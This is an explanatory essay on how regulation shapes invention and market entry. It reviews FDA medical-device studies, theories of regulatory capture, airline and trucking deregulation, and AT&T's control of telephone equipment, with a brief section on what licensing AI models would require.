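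Approval rules for generic drugs affect invention differently from approval rules for new drugs. A generic is a copy that other manufacturers may sell once the patent has expired and the FDA has approved it. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Casey Mulligan studied what happened after the government made that approval easier in 2017. More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The paper's model implies that easier approval discourages invention, because the original drug earns less when it has more competitors, but that consumers gain more from the competition than they lose from reduced invention.

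### The price of going first

The first company to bring a new kind of device to the FDA waits longer for approval than those that follow. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 34 percent, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process, which implies waits of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. The sample covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories, according to a report on an earlier draft, OrthoStreams' *What’s the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). By Stern's rough calculation, the extra wait costs a company the equivalent of at least 7 percent of its total spending on developing and launching a high-risk device. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for companies that came early. Stern notes that drugs are a fairly uniform category with decades of regulation behind them, according to FDAnews'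 *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. The FDA's demands for a new drug are therefore probably easier to predict.

Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. New technology seems to take longer because applicants must work out what the application should contain, rather than because it is harder to assess. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that when the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, later applicants' approval times fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months.

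The pioneer therefore pays to answer questions for the regulator, and its competitors can then use the answers. A company that can afford to wait may prefer to let a competitor go first, while one that is short of money may be unable to pay for the first approval. Publishing guidance removes a cost to newcomers without lowering the standard of proof.

### Moving devices to a lighter class

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, usually after years of experience with it. For example, it took about ten years to announce the move of daily-wear soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, partly because the evidence was in companies' confidential applications. Rogers compared device types that moved with similar ones that did not. Only 12 types moved from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative, while many more moved from Class II to Class I.

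The table gives the results from the preferred comparison in the December 2025 version, which differ from those in earlier drafts.

| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | Up about 140% | Up about 60%, but possibly by chance |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | From about 1 a year to 4 | No data, since most need no submission |
| Firms patenting in the field for the first time | Up about 160% | Up 72% |
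| Prices of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Down about 27% |
| Reported hospitalisations | Up by about 3 a year per device type | Down 61–71% |

Patents filed after a move from Class III to Class II also received more citations and were worth more to investors, so the increase did not consist of trivial inventions. Device submissions jumped at once because companies had products waiting or already on sale in Europe. Patents rose more gradually, as expected if the change had prompted new research.

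Companies with little experience of the FDA gained most. After a device type moved from Class III to Class II, the least experienced quarter of companies submitted about 850 percent more new devices, and the most experienced quarter about 50 percent more. The number of companies entering a device type with their first-ever FDA submission rose by 600 percent, from one every fourteen years to one every two years. Established companies from other parts of the industry accounted for about three-quarters of the additional entrants. The approval rules had evidently protected companies in each small market from large rivals as well as from start-ups.

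The fall in prices after moves to Class I is less certain. Rogers gives it as 32 percent, but that figure is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to about 27 percent. The estimate also depends on using a language model to match medical procedures to the devices they use. When human coders did the matching, the fall was only about 13 percent.

### Did patients come to harm?

In the preferred comparison in Rogers's paper, hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type after moves from Class III to Class II, from one every four years. The other two comparisons give similar increases, but these could be due to chance. Some increase is expected when hospitals use more devices, and too few of these device types had usable data on procedures to correct for it, so it is unclear whether the devices became more dangerous. The abstract's statement that severe adverse events do not increase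 is therefore more reassuring than the results for these moves.

Rogers finds a large improvement in safety after moves to Class I, but Fiedler identified a problem with the data in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a set of slides on an earlier draft. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves to Class I happened in the same years. The average device type had 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year before its move, yet the estimated reduction is 1.77 a year. Reports cannot fall below zero, so they must have risen faster for the comparison devices, perhaps because those devices were more dangerous or because the new reporting rules affected them differently.

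Rogers answers part of this objection. The improvement also appears in events per procedure for the 15 device types where this can be calculated, and companies mentioned safety more often in their patents. But dividing by the number of procedures does not correct for a change in who has to report.

Fiedler, an economist at Brookings, accepts the broader finding that device classes can strongly affect patents and entry. He doubts that the results would hold for other Class III devices, because the FDA chose unusual ones to reclassify. He also calls the overall effect on welfare "murky".

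### Lawsuits in place of review

Rogers attributes the safety improvement to companies becoming easier to sue. In the 1990s, many makers of Class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing to their FDA clearance. Class I devices have no clearance, so their makers are more likely to have to pay for injuries. Makers of devices moved from Class III to Class II still had the defence, which would explain why safety did not improve for those devices.

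Liability deters only companies that can pay. Suppose a $2 million design change would cut the chance of a $100 million judgment from 5 percent to 1 percent. A large company would save $4 million on average, so it makes the change. A company with $20 million in assets can lose only that much, so it would save $800,000 on average and has no financial reason to make the change. If clearance protects both companies from lawsuits, liability gives neither a reason to make it.

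The differences between large and small companies fit this account. After moves to Class I, larger companies became more than 150 percent more likely to patent a safety improvement, while smaller ones responded less. Among small companies, the share of injury claims that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply. Rogers also looked at devices that moved in 2015, whose makers had already lost the legal defence, and found no change in safety. The liability theory predicts this result, but one would also expect it if the earlier improvement had come from the reporting changes of the 1990s, so it does not settle Fiedler's objection.

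Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the companies' products. These checks could replace some of the FDA's work, but the premiums would add to the cost of entering the market. An insurer that knows nothing about a new company may charge it a high premium.

### The case for testing stents

Grennan and Town (2020) view American approval rules more favourably in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. They studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, between 2004 and 2013. European rules at the time required evidence that a stent was safe. American rules also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial.

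European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, compared with 11 in the United States, and stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. But European doctors knew less about the stents they were using. A trial had been published for only 20 percent of the stents sold in Europe alone, compared with 85 percent of those the FDA approved.

Grennan and Town tested whether the extra evidence was useful by looking at how European doctors used stents while American trials were under way. As results came in, use of those stents became steadier and rose on average. Stents without an American trial showed neither pattern. Doctors learned almost nothing from using a stent, because nobody systematically linked which stent a patient received to how the patient fared.

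They then estimated that total surplus, the benefit to buyers plus the profit of sellers, would be greatest if trials lasted at least 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required. That length is statistically indistinguishable from American policy. Europe could have gained 3 to 7 percent by testing more, and it was already benefiting from American tests. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, Europeans would have lost 6.4 percent.

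Better monitoring after sale could be more valuable still. If doctors learned as much from it as they do from trials, at no extra cost, the gain would be 15 to 18 percent. This is an upper limit because monitoring always costs something.

Grennan and Town note that the European Union changed its rules in 2017 to require more data on high-risk devices before and after sale. Longer assessment uses up patent time, and *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes extending protection as one possible remedy. It cites a model in which three more years of protection for high-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the European market by about 13 percent. Like most patent extensions, this would reward invention by delaying competition.

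### How the findings fit together

Stents were still changing between 2004 and 2013. A bad stent could kill a patient, and doctors could not tell good stents from bad ones without a trial. The device types that Rogers studied had been in use for years, and the FDA had chosen them because it thought their risks were manageable. A trial is more useful when there is more to learn, so both studies can be right about the products they cover.

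Rogers tries to identify when a device is old enough for lighter rules. On average, moving a device type from Class III to Class II no longer worsened safety once the type was at least 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was 63 years. More than 80 percent of Class III types are already more than 30 years old. But these thresholds come from few cases and imprecise estimates, and a device's age is only a rough guide to how well people understand its failures. The evidence supports reviewing old classifications one by one more than it supports an automatic rule.

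Grennan and Town study how many of the stents that companies had already invented should reach patients, and when. They do not count inventions that companies never attempted because of the cost of approval, and Rogers finds that such losses can be large. The best amount of testing might therefore be somewhat lower than the stent study suggests, though nobody has estimated by how much.

The stent study also weakens Peltzman's case against the 1962 law. He measured a drug's true value by doctors' demand for it after four years, which assumes that doctors learn from experience. If they learn as little from prescribing as they did from implanting stents, they might keep prescribing a worthless drug for years, so steady demand would not show that a drug is valuable. His evidence that the number of new drugs fell does not depend on that assumption.

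### What would have to be true of AI

Proposals to license AI models often cite the FDA as an example. The comparison holds only if a test before sale predicts how the product behaves afterwards. A stent has one purpose and stays the same after approval, but a developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and customers may use it for work that nobody tested. Software that reads X-rays is much closer to a medical device than a general-purpose assistant is, provided that large updates lead to new tests.

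Testing would also have to give buyers information they could not easily get themselves. Buyers of AI-written code can run it to see whether it works, but a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first may never learn which illnesses the AI missed. An independent trial is more useful to the hospital and could help an unknown developer win customers.

The regulator would need to know what evidence to ask for. If it has to work that out with the first applicant, the delay could be ruinous in a fast-moving field. A 7.2-month wait uses up 6 percent of a product's commercial life if that life is ten years, but 40 percent if competitors overtake the product in eighteen months. Published standards would help, though they could go out of date as quickly as the products do.

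Lighter rules for mature products would require a reliable record of how those products fail. AI systems can get as much use in months as some devices get in decades. But the stent study shows that people learn little from a product's use unless somebody collects the results, and a new model may fail in ways the old one did not.

Lawsuits could replace approval only if victims could trace the harm to a product and its maker could pay for it. Both conditions might hold when an AI system misdiagnoses a patient. But if a disaster cost more than any company is worth, even the largest developer, like the device maker with $20 million, would be unable to pay for all the harm. Product liability also does not cover the loss to a nurse whose pay falls because an AI tool works well.

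## How established firms come to influence the rules

A firm can profit from a rule without helping to make it, as the largest American drug companies may have done after 1962. Theories of regulatory capture are meant to explain when established firms seek such rules and why politicians agree to them. The American airline and trucking industries provide a good test of these theories, because the federal government kept newcomers out of both for about four decades and then stopped.

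### Why a small group can beat a large one

In the 1960s the United States limited oil imports. By Stigler's figures, the limits cost buyers of petroleum products at least $5 billion a year and were worth about $2.5 billion a year to the industry. The cost came to roughly $25 a year per American, and hardly anyone would study oil policy to save that much. If a hundred companies had shared the gain equally, each would have received $25 million a year, enough to justify hiring lobbyists.

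Elections do little to correct this. Voters choose between candidates with positions on hundreds of issues, and cannot vote on a single issue such as oil imports. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten well-funded enemies and wins few votes. Parties need both votes and money, and an organised industry can supply some of each. Organising is easier for a few large firms than for many small ones, because every firm benefits from a favourable law whether or not it helped pay for the campaign.

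Stigler lists four things an industry may want from the state: cash, limits on new firms, fixed prices, and action against substitutes. Butter producers, for example, wanted to suppress margarine, and building unions used building codes to resist labour-saving materials. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of new firms, since they would claim a share of any cash the state provided.

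Even an industry that gets the rules it wants has to share the benefits in ways it would not choose. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, small refiners had more influence in Washington than in the market. The smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, while the largest received only 3.8 percent.

### Railways, farmers and the weight of trucks

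Stigler tested the theory on state laws that limited the weight of trucks. By the early 1930s every state had one, and trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good. He also expected higher limits where railways carried freight over long distances, because trucks competed mainly on short journeys and those railways had less to fear. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states, he found

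weight limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × farm trucks + 0.0287 × rail haul + 0.2641 × good roads

The limit is in thousands of pounds. "Farm trucks" is the number of trucks per 1,000 farm workers, "rail haul" is the average distance in miles that railways carried a ton of freight, and "good roads" is the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface. A state where the average rail haul was 100 miles longer therefore allowed trucks to weigh about 2,900 pounds more. The actual limits ranged from 13,400 pounds in Louisiana to 33,600 in New York.

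The three factors account for half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the link with road quality could be due to chance. Long rail hauls were also typical of thinly populated western states, which may have had other reasons to tolerate heavy trucks. A critic in ProMarket notes that Stigler ran only the most basic regressions and did not check whether the results held under other assumptions.

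The wording of two state laws is more convincing evidence of railway influence. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but to 14,000 pounds if it served only one, even though the same load does the same damage to a road in either case.

### Why an industry rarely gets everything

In Stigler's account one group wins. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, assumed instead that a regulator needs some support from both producers and customers. The regulator chooses a price to

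maximise M(p, π), subject to π = f(p, c)

- M is the regulator's political support, measured in net votes.
- p is the price. Raising it loses support among customers.
- π is the industry's profit. Raising it gains support among producers.
- f(p, c) is the profit the industry can earn at that price, given its production costs c.

The regulator raises the price until the votes lost by adding another dollar equal the votes gained from the extra profit. The resulting price is always below the monopoly price, because a small cut from the monopoly price pleases customers and barely reduces producers' profit.

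Take an invented product that costs $20 to make, and suppose customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. The regulator's choice depends on how much political support a dollar of profit brings, compared with a dollar of benefit to customers:

| Political value of a dollar of profit | Price | Industry profit | Benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a dollar for customers | $20 | $0 | $3,200 |
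| 3 times as much | $52 | $1,536 | $1,152 |
| 10 times as much | $58 | $1,596 | $886 |
| Customers do not count | $60 | $1,600 | $800 |

An industry that "rarely gets everything" from regulation can still get most of the profit a monopoly would earn. For example, if demand is linear and unit costs are constant, a regulator who gives profit three times the weight of consumers' gains would set a price that earns producers 96 percent of monopoly profit. Peltzman acknowledged that one cannot tell from the theory alone how far the price will fall below the monopoly level.

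The theory also predicts that regulators gain most from intervening in industries that would otherwise be very competitive or monopolies, because prices there are furthest from the political compromise. That could explain why American governments regulated both railways and taxis. It also predicts that regulators will favour producers more in a slump, so that customers absorb some of the industry's losses. Consistent with this, Congress brought trucking and airlines under federal control during the Depression. A regulator may also subsidise some customers at the expense of others if that wins more support.

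### Allies with better motives

In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and was surprised that some companies feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the closures remove their competition for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers have money to spend on getting it passed.

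In the invented case of the nurse trial, a patients' charity might campaign for longer trials while an established developer quietly paid for lobbyists. The charity could be right about the danger to patients. Finding a bootlegger shows who would profit from a rule, but the rule may still be a good one.

### When higher costs are profitable

A large firm may support a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out how much more for a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. The dominant firm gains if

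ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

- ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost per unit.
- ΔMC is the rise in what it costs rivals to make one more unit.
- σ is the dominant firm's share of the market.
- ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises 1 percent.
- εₛ is the percentage by which rivals increase their output when the price rises 1 percent.

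The right-hand side is how much the market price rises if the dominant firm keeps its output the same. Suppose the firm has 60 percent of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2.5. A safety standard that costs rivals $10 a unit then raises the price by $5, so the dominant firm gains if the standard costs it less than $5 a unit. If customers were twice as sensitive to price, so that ε was 2, the price would rise by only $3.33, and the firm would gain only if the standard cost it less than that.

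This way of harming rivals has advantages over selling at a loss to drive them out. The dominant firm profits immediately, even if its rivals stay in business. Higher wages can have the same effect as a product standard. Salop and Scheffman cite an analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small firms, which relied heavily on labour, than for the dominant firms, which used more machinery. Such an agreement can help the workers who keep their jobs and still reduce competition.

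### Information, careers and a shared outlook

An industry can also influence regulators without offering votes or money. In complex fields such as finance, regulators depend on companies for information. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that decisions may then favour industry even if the regulator wants only to serve the public, as Moss and Carpenter describe in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book on capture. Relying on companies may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

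Firms can also gain influence through officials' careers, because officials who hope to work for a company they regulate have a reason not to offend it. But industry experience can make someone a better regulator, so a job change is not proof of a favour. James Kwak, a legal scholar, uses "cultural capture" to describe cases in which regulators adopt the industry's worldview and sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps the public.

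The idea of regulatory capture is older than the term. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to increasingly share the railways' views and to protect them from harsher laws. Scholars often quote the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it contains only a prediction by an interested observer.

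### Forty years without a new major airline

From 1938 an American airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) for every route between states. The board also approved fares, which were usually the same for every airline on a route. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, eventually became responsible for safety.

Sixteen airlines kept the routes they already had in 1938. Up to the mid-1970s, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service and admitted no new trunk airlines, its term for the major long-distance carriers, though it did admit smaller local airlines. Keller (2018) recounts in *40 Years of Airline Deregulation* that even a request for one more route could take months or years, partly because competitors appealed. By 1974 mergers had reduced the trunk airlines to 11, although their domestic traffic had grown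 from 430 million passenger-miles in 1939 to 121 billion.

Flights within a single state were outside the CAB's control, so researchers could compare their fares with those the CAB regulated. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew only within California, often charged less than the national airlines and put more passengers on each plane. The economist Theodore Keeler used its experience to estimate what the national airlines would have charged under free competition. Congress's audit office, the GAO, extended his estimates in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977) and found that from 1969 to 1974 actual fares were on average 22 to 52 percent higher than they would have been with competition, which cost passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year.

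Much of that money did not become profit. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by offering more flights, and in 1969 barely half of the seats on domestic flights were filled. In return for higher fares, passengers got less crowded planes and a better choice of departure times, so GAO's figure overstates what they lost. The figure also depends on the assumption that other airlines could have copied the efficiency of the Californian ones.

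### Trucking licences

In trucking there is more evidence that firms asked for regulation. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, trucking companies obtained state laws that controlled entry and prices, sometimes with the help of railways, and then asked for federal regulation in the mid-1930s. In 1935 Congress gave the ICC power over trucking between states. Existing firms could claim licences under a grandfather clause, while newcomers had to show that the public needed their service.

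By Stigler's count, the ICC received about 85,000 new applications between 1944 and 1967, yet the number of operating carriers fell from about 21,000 to 16,000. Freight volume was growing fast, and a small trucking firm can operate about as cheaply as a large one, so one would have expected the number of firms to rise. However, these figures do not show how many newcomers the ICC turned away, because existing firms also applied for extra routes and some carriers merged.

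The price of the licences is clearer evidence. Some sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars, although they only allowed the holder to carry certain goods on certain routes. Nobody would pay that much unless the limit on competition made trucking more profitable.

The rules' effect on prices became clear in the 1950s, when courts decided that the exemption of farm products from ICC control covered fresh and frozen poultry. The US Department of Agriculture found that the cost of trucking poultry then fell by about a third.

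### What happened when the limits went

Congress voted in October 1978 to phase out control of airline routes and fares, and the CAB closed at the end of 1984. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that fares were about 22 percent lower than they would have been under continued regulation. This fits GAO's earlier estimates, which imply a fall of 18 to 34 percent. Deregulation let dozens of new airlines start, but most failed, and by the 2010s, after a series of mergers, four companies carried most domestic passengers.

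The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made it much easier to enter trucking. The number of licensed carriers more than doubled within ten years, to over 40,000, and the old licences lost nearly all their value. The Cato Institute's *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation* criticised the reform for leaving some federal controls and all state controls in place. Congress overrode most of the state controls in 1994.

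The reform hurt truck drivers. The economist Nancy Rose found that unionised drivers earned about 50 percent more than non-union drivers before deregulation and less than 30 percent more afterwards. She estimated that they had received at least two-thirds of the extra income that regulation created. Keeping out new firms had therefore raised many workers' pay at the expense of shippers, consumers and people who wanted to start a trucking business.

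### Why did the industries lose?

Stigler's theory, published in 1971, has trouble explaining these reforms. Within a decade, Congress had opened two of his main examples, airlines and trucking, to competition. Most large airlines opposed the change at first, though United, the largest, came to support it. The trucking companies' association and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought the 1980 trucking law and lost.

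Yandle argues that regulation had become less valuable to the firms it protected. Higher fuel prices had raised the cost of roundabout routes and empty return journeys, and people had moved away from the places the old routes served. New technology had also reduced the value of AT&T's telephone monopoly. This explanation fits airlines fairly well, since they were already spending much of their extra income on empty seats. It fits trucking less well, because companies there still had valuable licences to lose.

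Politics also changed. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that gave the public a simple comparison of airline fares within California and on similar flights across state lines. President Ford, a Republican, and Kennedy, a Democrat, both proposed reforms, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. By 1977 the CAB itself had concluded that its controls no longer served the public, and it began to relax them before Congress acted, which a completely captured agency would have been unlikely to do.

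Peltzman's theory can explain a defeat for producers if customers become better informed or more likely to vote on the issue. But unless someone measures the change in political support separately, the theory can explain almost any outcome after the fact.

### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss think that scholars diagnose capture too easily. Stigler recommended inferring a law's real purpose from who benefits, but almost every rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some. Participants are also unreliable judges of capture. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, examined 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents and argues that people who fail to get what they want are more likely to call the process captured.

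Carpenter and Moss would require a claim of capture to meet three conditions:

- It states what the public interest is, in a way that others could show to be wrong.
- It shows that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
- It shows that the industry intended this and took action that plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss consider airline regulation the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find proof of the industry's intent and action hard to find. The evidence of intent may be stronger for trucking, because trucking firms sought the rules. But many people in the Depression also feared that unlimited competition would destroy jobs, so the industry's campaign may not have been decisive. The standard probably misses some real cases, since companies seldom write down that they want to harm the public.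 Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations are now more common than missed cases.

They also distinguish weak capture, where a rule still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits of $100 million a year and costs $60 million. If industry influence wastes another $25 million, the public still gains $15 million, so the capture is weak and the government should try to repair the rule. If influence wastes $50 million, the public loses $10 million, so the capture is strong and the government should abolish or replace the rule.

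If the airlines were responsible for the CAB's limits on competition, those limits look like strong capture by this measure, because they cost passengers a lot and were not needed for safety. A drug regulator that large companies have influenced might still prevent enough harm to be worth keeping.

### Capture that weakens rules

Companies often want fewer rules. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry gets a regulator to weaken or neglect rules that serve the public. They think this is now more common than capture that keeps out newcomers. One reason is that firms can agree more easily on lower costs for everyone than on a barrier that helps some and hurts others.

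Mortgage lending before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 is a plausible example of an industry using its influence to escape rules. Two federal bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, and banks could choose a legal form that put them under the most lenient regulator. If the industry brought this about against the public interest, abolishing the remaining rules would have made the harm worse. People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture also need to say whether they mean seeking rules that hinder rivals or escaping rules altogether.

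Weak enforcement can have causes other than capture by industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, many people blamed capture of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry did have influence, but that voters and legislators had also favoured drilling and given the agency conflicting aims. New staff with no ties to the oil industry would still have faced those aims.

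### Safeguards

Publicity is one of the best-supported ways to limit established firms' influence over the rules. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of the early twentieth century which found that members of Congress were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after investigative journalists had written about an issue. In 1980, after national coverage of the contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed a law to clean up toxic waste despite strong opposition from the chemical industry. Mine inspectors also enforce safety rules more aggressively after a well-publicised disaster. Publicity is less useful against barriers to entry, because journalists are less likely to cover a company that never opened.

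An agency with its own experts depends less on companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates firearms and found that the health agencies were more independent of the industries they regulated, which he attributes partly to their scientific staff. He compared only four agencies, and gun owners are unusually well organised, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expertise. McCarty suggests giving specialists attractive careers in government so that they do not need to seek their next job in the industry.

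Agencies can also hear from more people. American regulators generally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, so consumer groups and small firms can learn about it before it is adopted. Large companies have more staff to write comments, but Susan Webb Yackee found that state and local officials could counter business influence on transport rules. Daniel Schwarcz found that official consumer representatives work best when they have expertise, public legitimacy and a clear common purpose.

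Reviewers outside an agency can catch what it misses. Courts can strike down a rule that has little evidence behind it, but only if someone with the legal right to sue brings a case. A White House office compares the costs and benefits of major rules, and because it deals with every industry, it should be harder for any one of them to capture. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz want the office to also review agencies' failures to act, since an industry that prefers weak rules may only need to stop an agency from writing a rule.

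Dividing authority among several regulators makes it harder for a company to win over all of them. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed this in a model in which no single regulator has all the information about a firm. But if regulators are already short of expertise, dividing authority among them may leave each one more dependent on the industry.

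## Telephones and broadcasting: rules that closed markets and rules that opened them

An airline can compete once it has permission to fly, but a new telephone company also needs a connection to everyone its customers want to call. If an established firm owns the lines to those people, the newcomer depends on its rival. In the United States that rival was AT&T, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, which headed a group of companies called the Bell System. Government rules helped AT&T dominate the industry for most of the twentieth century, and other rules later forced it to accept competition.

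### The bargain of 1913

After Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market. AT&T's share fell from 95 percent in 1894 to 49 percent in 1907, and its return on investment fell from 46 to 8 percent, according to *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai* (Pai, 2013). Meanwhile, the number of telephones rose from 270,000 to about six million.

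The independent telephone companies were the first to ask for regulation, turning to state legislatures from 1904 for protection against AT&T. States began to review rates and to require companies to connect one another's calls. AT&T fought these laws at first, but Theodore Vail, who took over the company in 1907, accepted regulation and bought up competitors, promising "universal service" from a single system.

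The Justice Department responded with an antitrust suit. To settle it, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury promised the attorney general in a letter of 19 December 1913 that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying independent telephone companies, and connect the independents to its long-distance lines. The independents called the offer "a gift from Santa Claus Bell", and the president called it "very gratifying" in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913).

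AT&T's promise to stop buying competitors did not last. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* recounts that in 1914 the attorney general allowed competing local networks to merge, even when one belonged to AT&T. From 1917 AT&T could buy an independent if it sold as many telephones to other independents as it acquired. For example, if AT&T and an independent competed in two towns, each could take over one town, which would keep both firms in business but leave customers in both towns with only one telephone company.

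An independent that accepted AT&T's promised long-distance connection also had to use AT&T's lines wherever it could. A new long-distance company would therefore have found few independents free to become its customers unless it could match AT&T's whole network.

Pai, a critic of such bargains who later chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), calls the settlement "regulatory-capture in action". AT&T proposed the terms and gained from them, but it was under threat of a lawsuit. The settlement also dealt with a real nuisance, since people on unconnected networks could not call each other and some businesses paid for two telephones. Later decisions to allow mergers and swaps caused much of the damage to local competition.

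In 1934 Congress created the FCC and gave it authority over telephone service between states. Telephone companies had to file documents with the FCC, called tariffs, that set out their prices and conditions of service. A tariff in force binds customers much as a law does, so AT&T could write conditions that suited it, backed by the FCC's authority.

### The ban on outside equipment

One of those conditions barred customers from attaching any device the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T had put such terms in private contracts as early as 1899. It said it needed full control of the equipment because it was responsible for making the network work. The ban also protected its manufacturing company, Western Electric.

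The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. AT&T told customers that the cup broke the rules and that they could lose their service, and some shops stopped selling it. The Hush-A-Phone Corporation had to bring the case itself, in December 1948. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) corrects the popular story that AT&T sued the company. AT&T did not need to sue, because it could disconnect customers.

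The FCC held hearings in 1950 and heard final arguments in November 1951, then took four more years to decide. It found that the cup did no physical harm to the network but upheld the ban because a voice spoken into the cup could sound fainter and less clear at the other end. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956). The judges pointed out that customers were free to get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that only the two people on the call would notice. They held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

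AT&T then changed its tariff as little as it could. It still banned any device that made an electrical connection, and it used the new wording against the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone call to a two-way radio. Thomas Carter, a Texan, had sold 3,500 of them by 1966 to dealers whose customers included people working far from a telephone line. The oil industry and large retailers supported Carter before the FCC. The independent telephone companies' association, whose members had once needed protection from AT&T, sided with AT&T.

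AT&T argued that outside equipment would divide responsibility for the network, and that its makers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC answered in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) that telephone companies could set and update reasonable technical standards, and that owners of outdated devices would have to adapt or stop using them. The FCC struck down the whole ban on outside equipment because an exception for the Carterfone alone would have left every other inventor to bring a separate case.

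### Nine more years of adaptors

Even then, AT&T controlled the connection. From January 1969 customers could connect their own equipment electrically only through a protective device that AT&T supplied. Suppose AT&T can provide a modem, which lets computers exchange data by telephone, for $20 a month, and a competitor can provide one for $17. If the competitor's customers must also pay $5 a month for the protective device, which AT&T's own modem does not need, their total is $22 and AT&T keeps the business.

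State regulators opposed opening the equipment market because profits on equipment helped keep local telephone bills low, and customers who bought their equipment elsewhere would reduce those profits. According to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*, the regulators' national association studied 1,523 cases of trouble with outside equipment and concluded in 1973 that such equipment had harmed service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Nebraska ruled that anyone who connected a private office switchboard to lines within the state was a telephone company and needed a certificate to operate.

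In 1975 the FCC decided to let customers plug in any device that met published technical standards, without an adaptor. The rules ran to 112 pages and required AT&T to certify its own products too. Courts upheld the rules in 1977, almost 29 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint. By then, according to Tran, the market had filled with answering machines, office switchboards and telephones in new shapes and colours. Bell's own laboratories had built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if their calls might be recorded.

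### Radio, FM and cable television

Broadcasters needed a place on the airwaves rather than a connection to a competitor's wires, so the government itself controlled entry.

| Rule | Who wanted it | Official reason | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Act of 1927, which required a federal licence to broadcast in the public interest | Large commercial stations and Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary | Stations were drowning each other out | Small stations, many of them run by colleges, and later applicants |
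| Move of FM radio from around 45 to around 100 megahertz, 1945 | RCA, which owned the NBC network and wanted room for television at lower frequencies | Signals reflected by the upper atmosphere would cause interference | FM stations, the inventor Edwin Armstrong, and owners of some 400,000 receivers that no longer worked |
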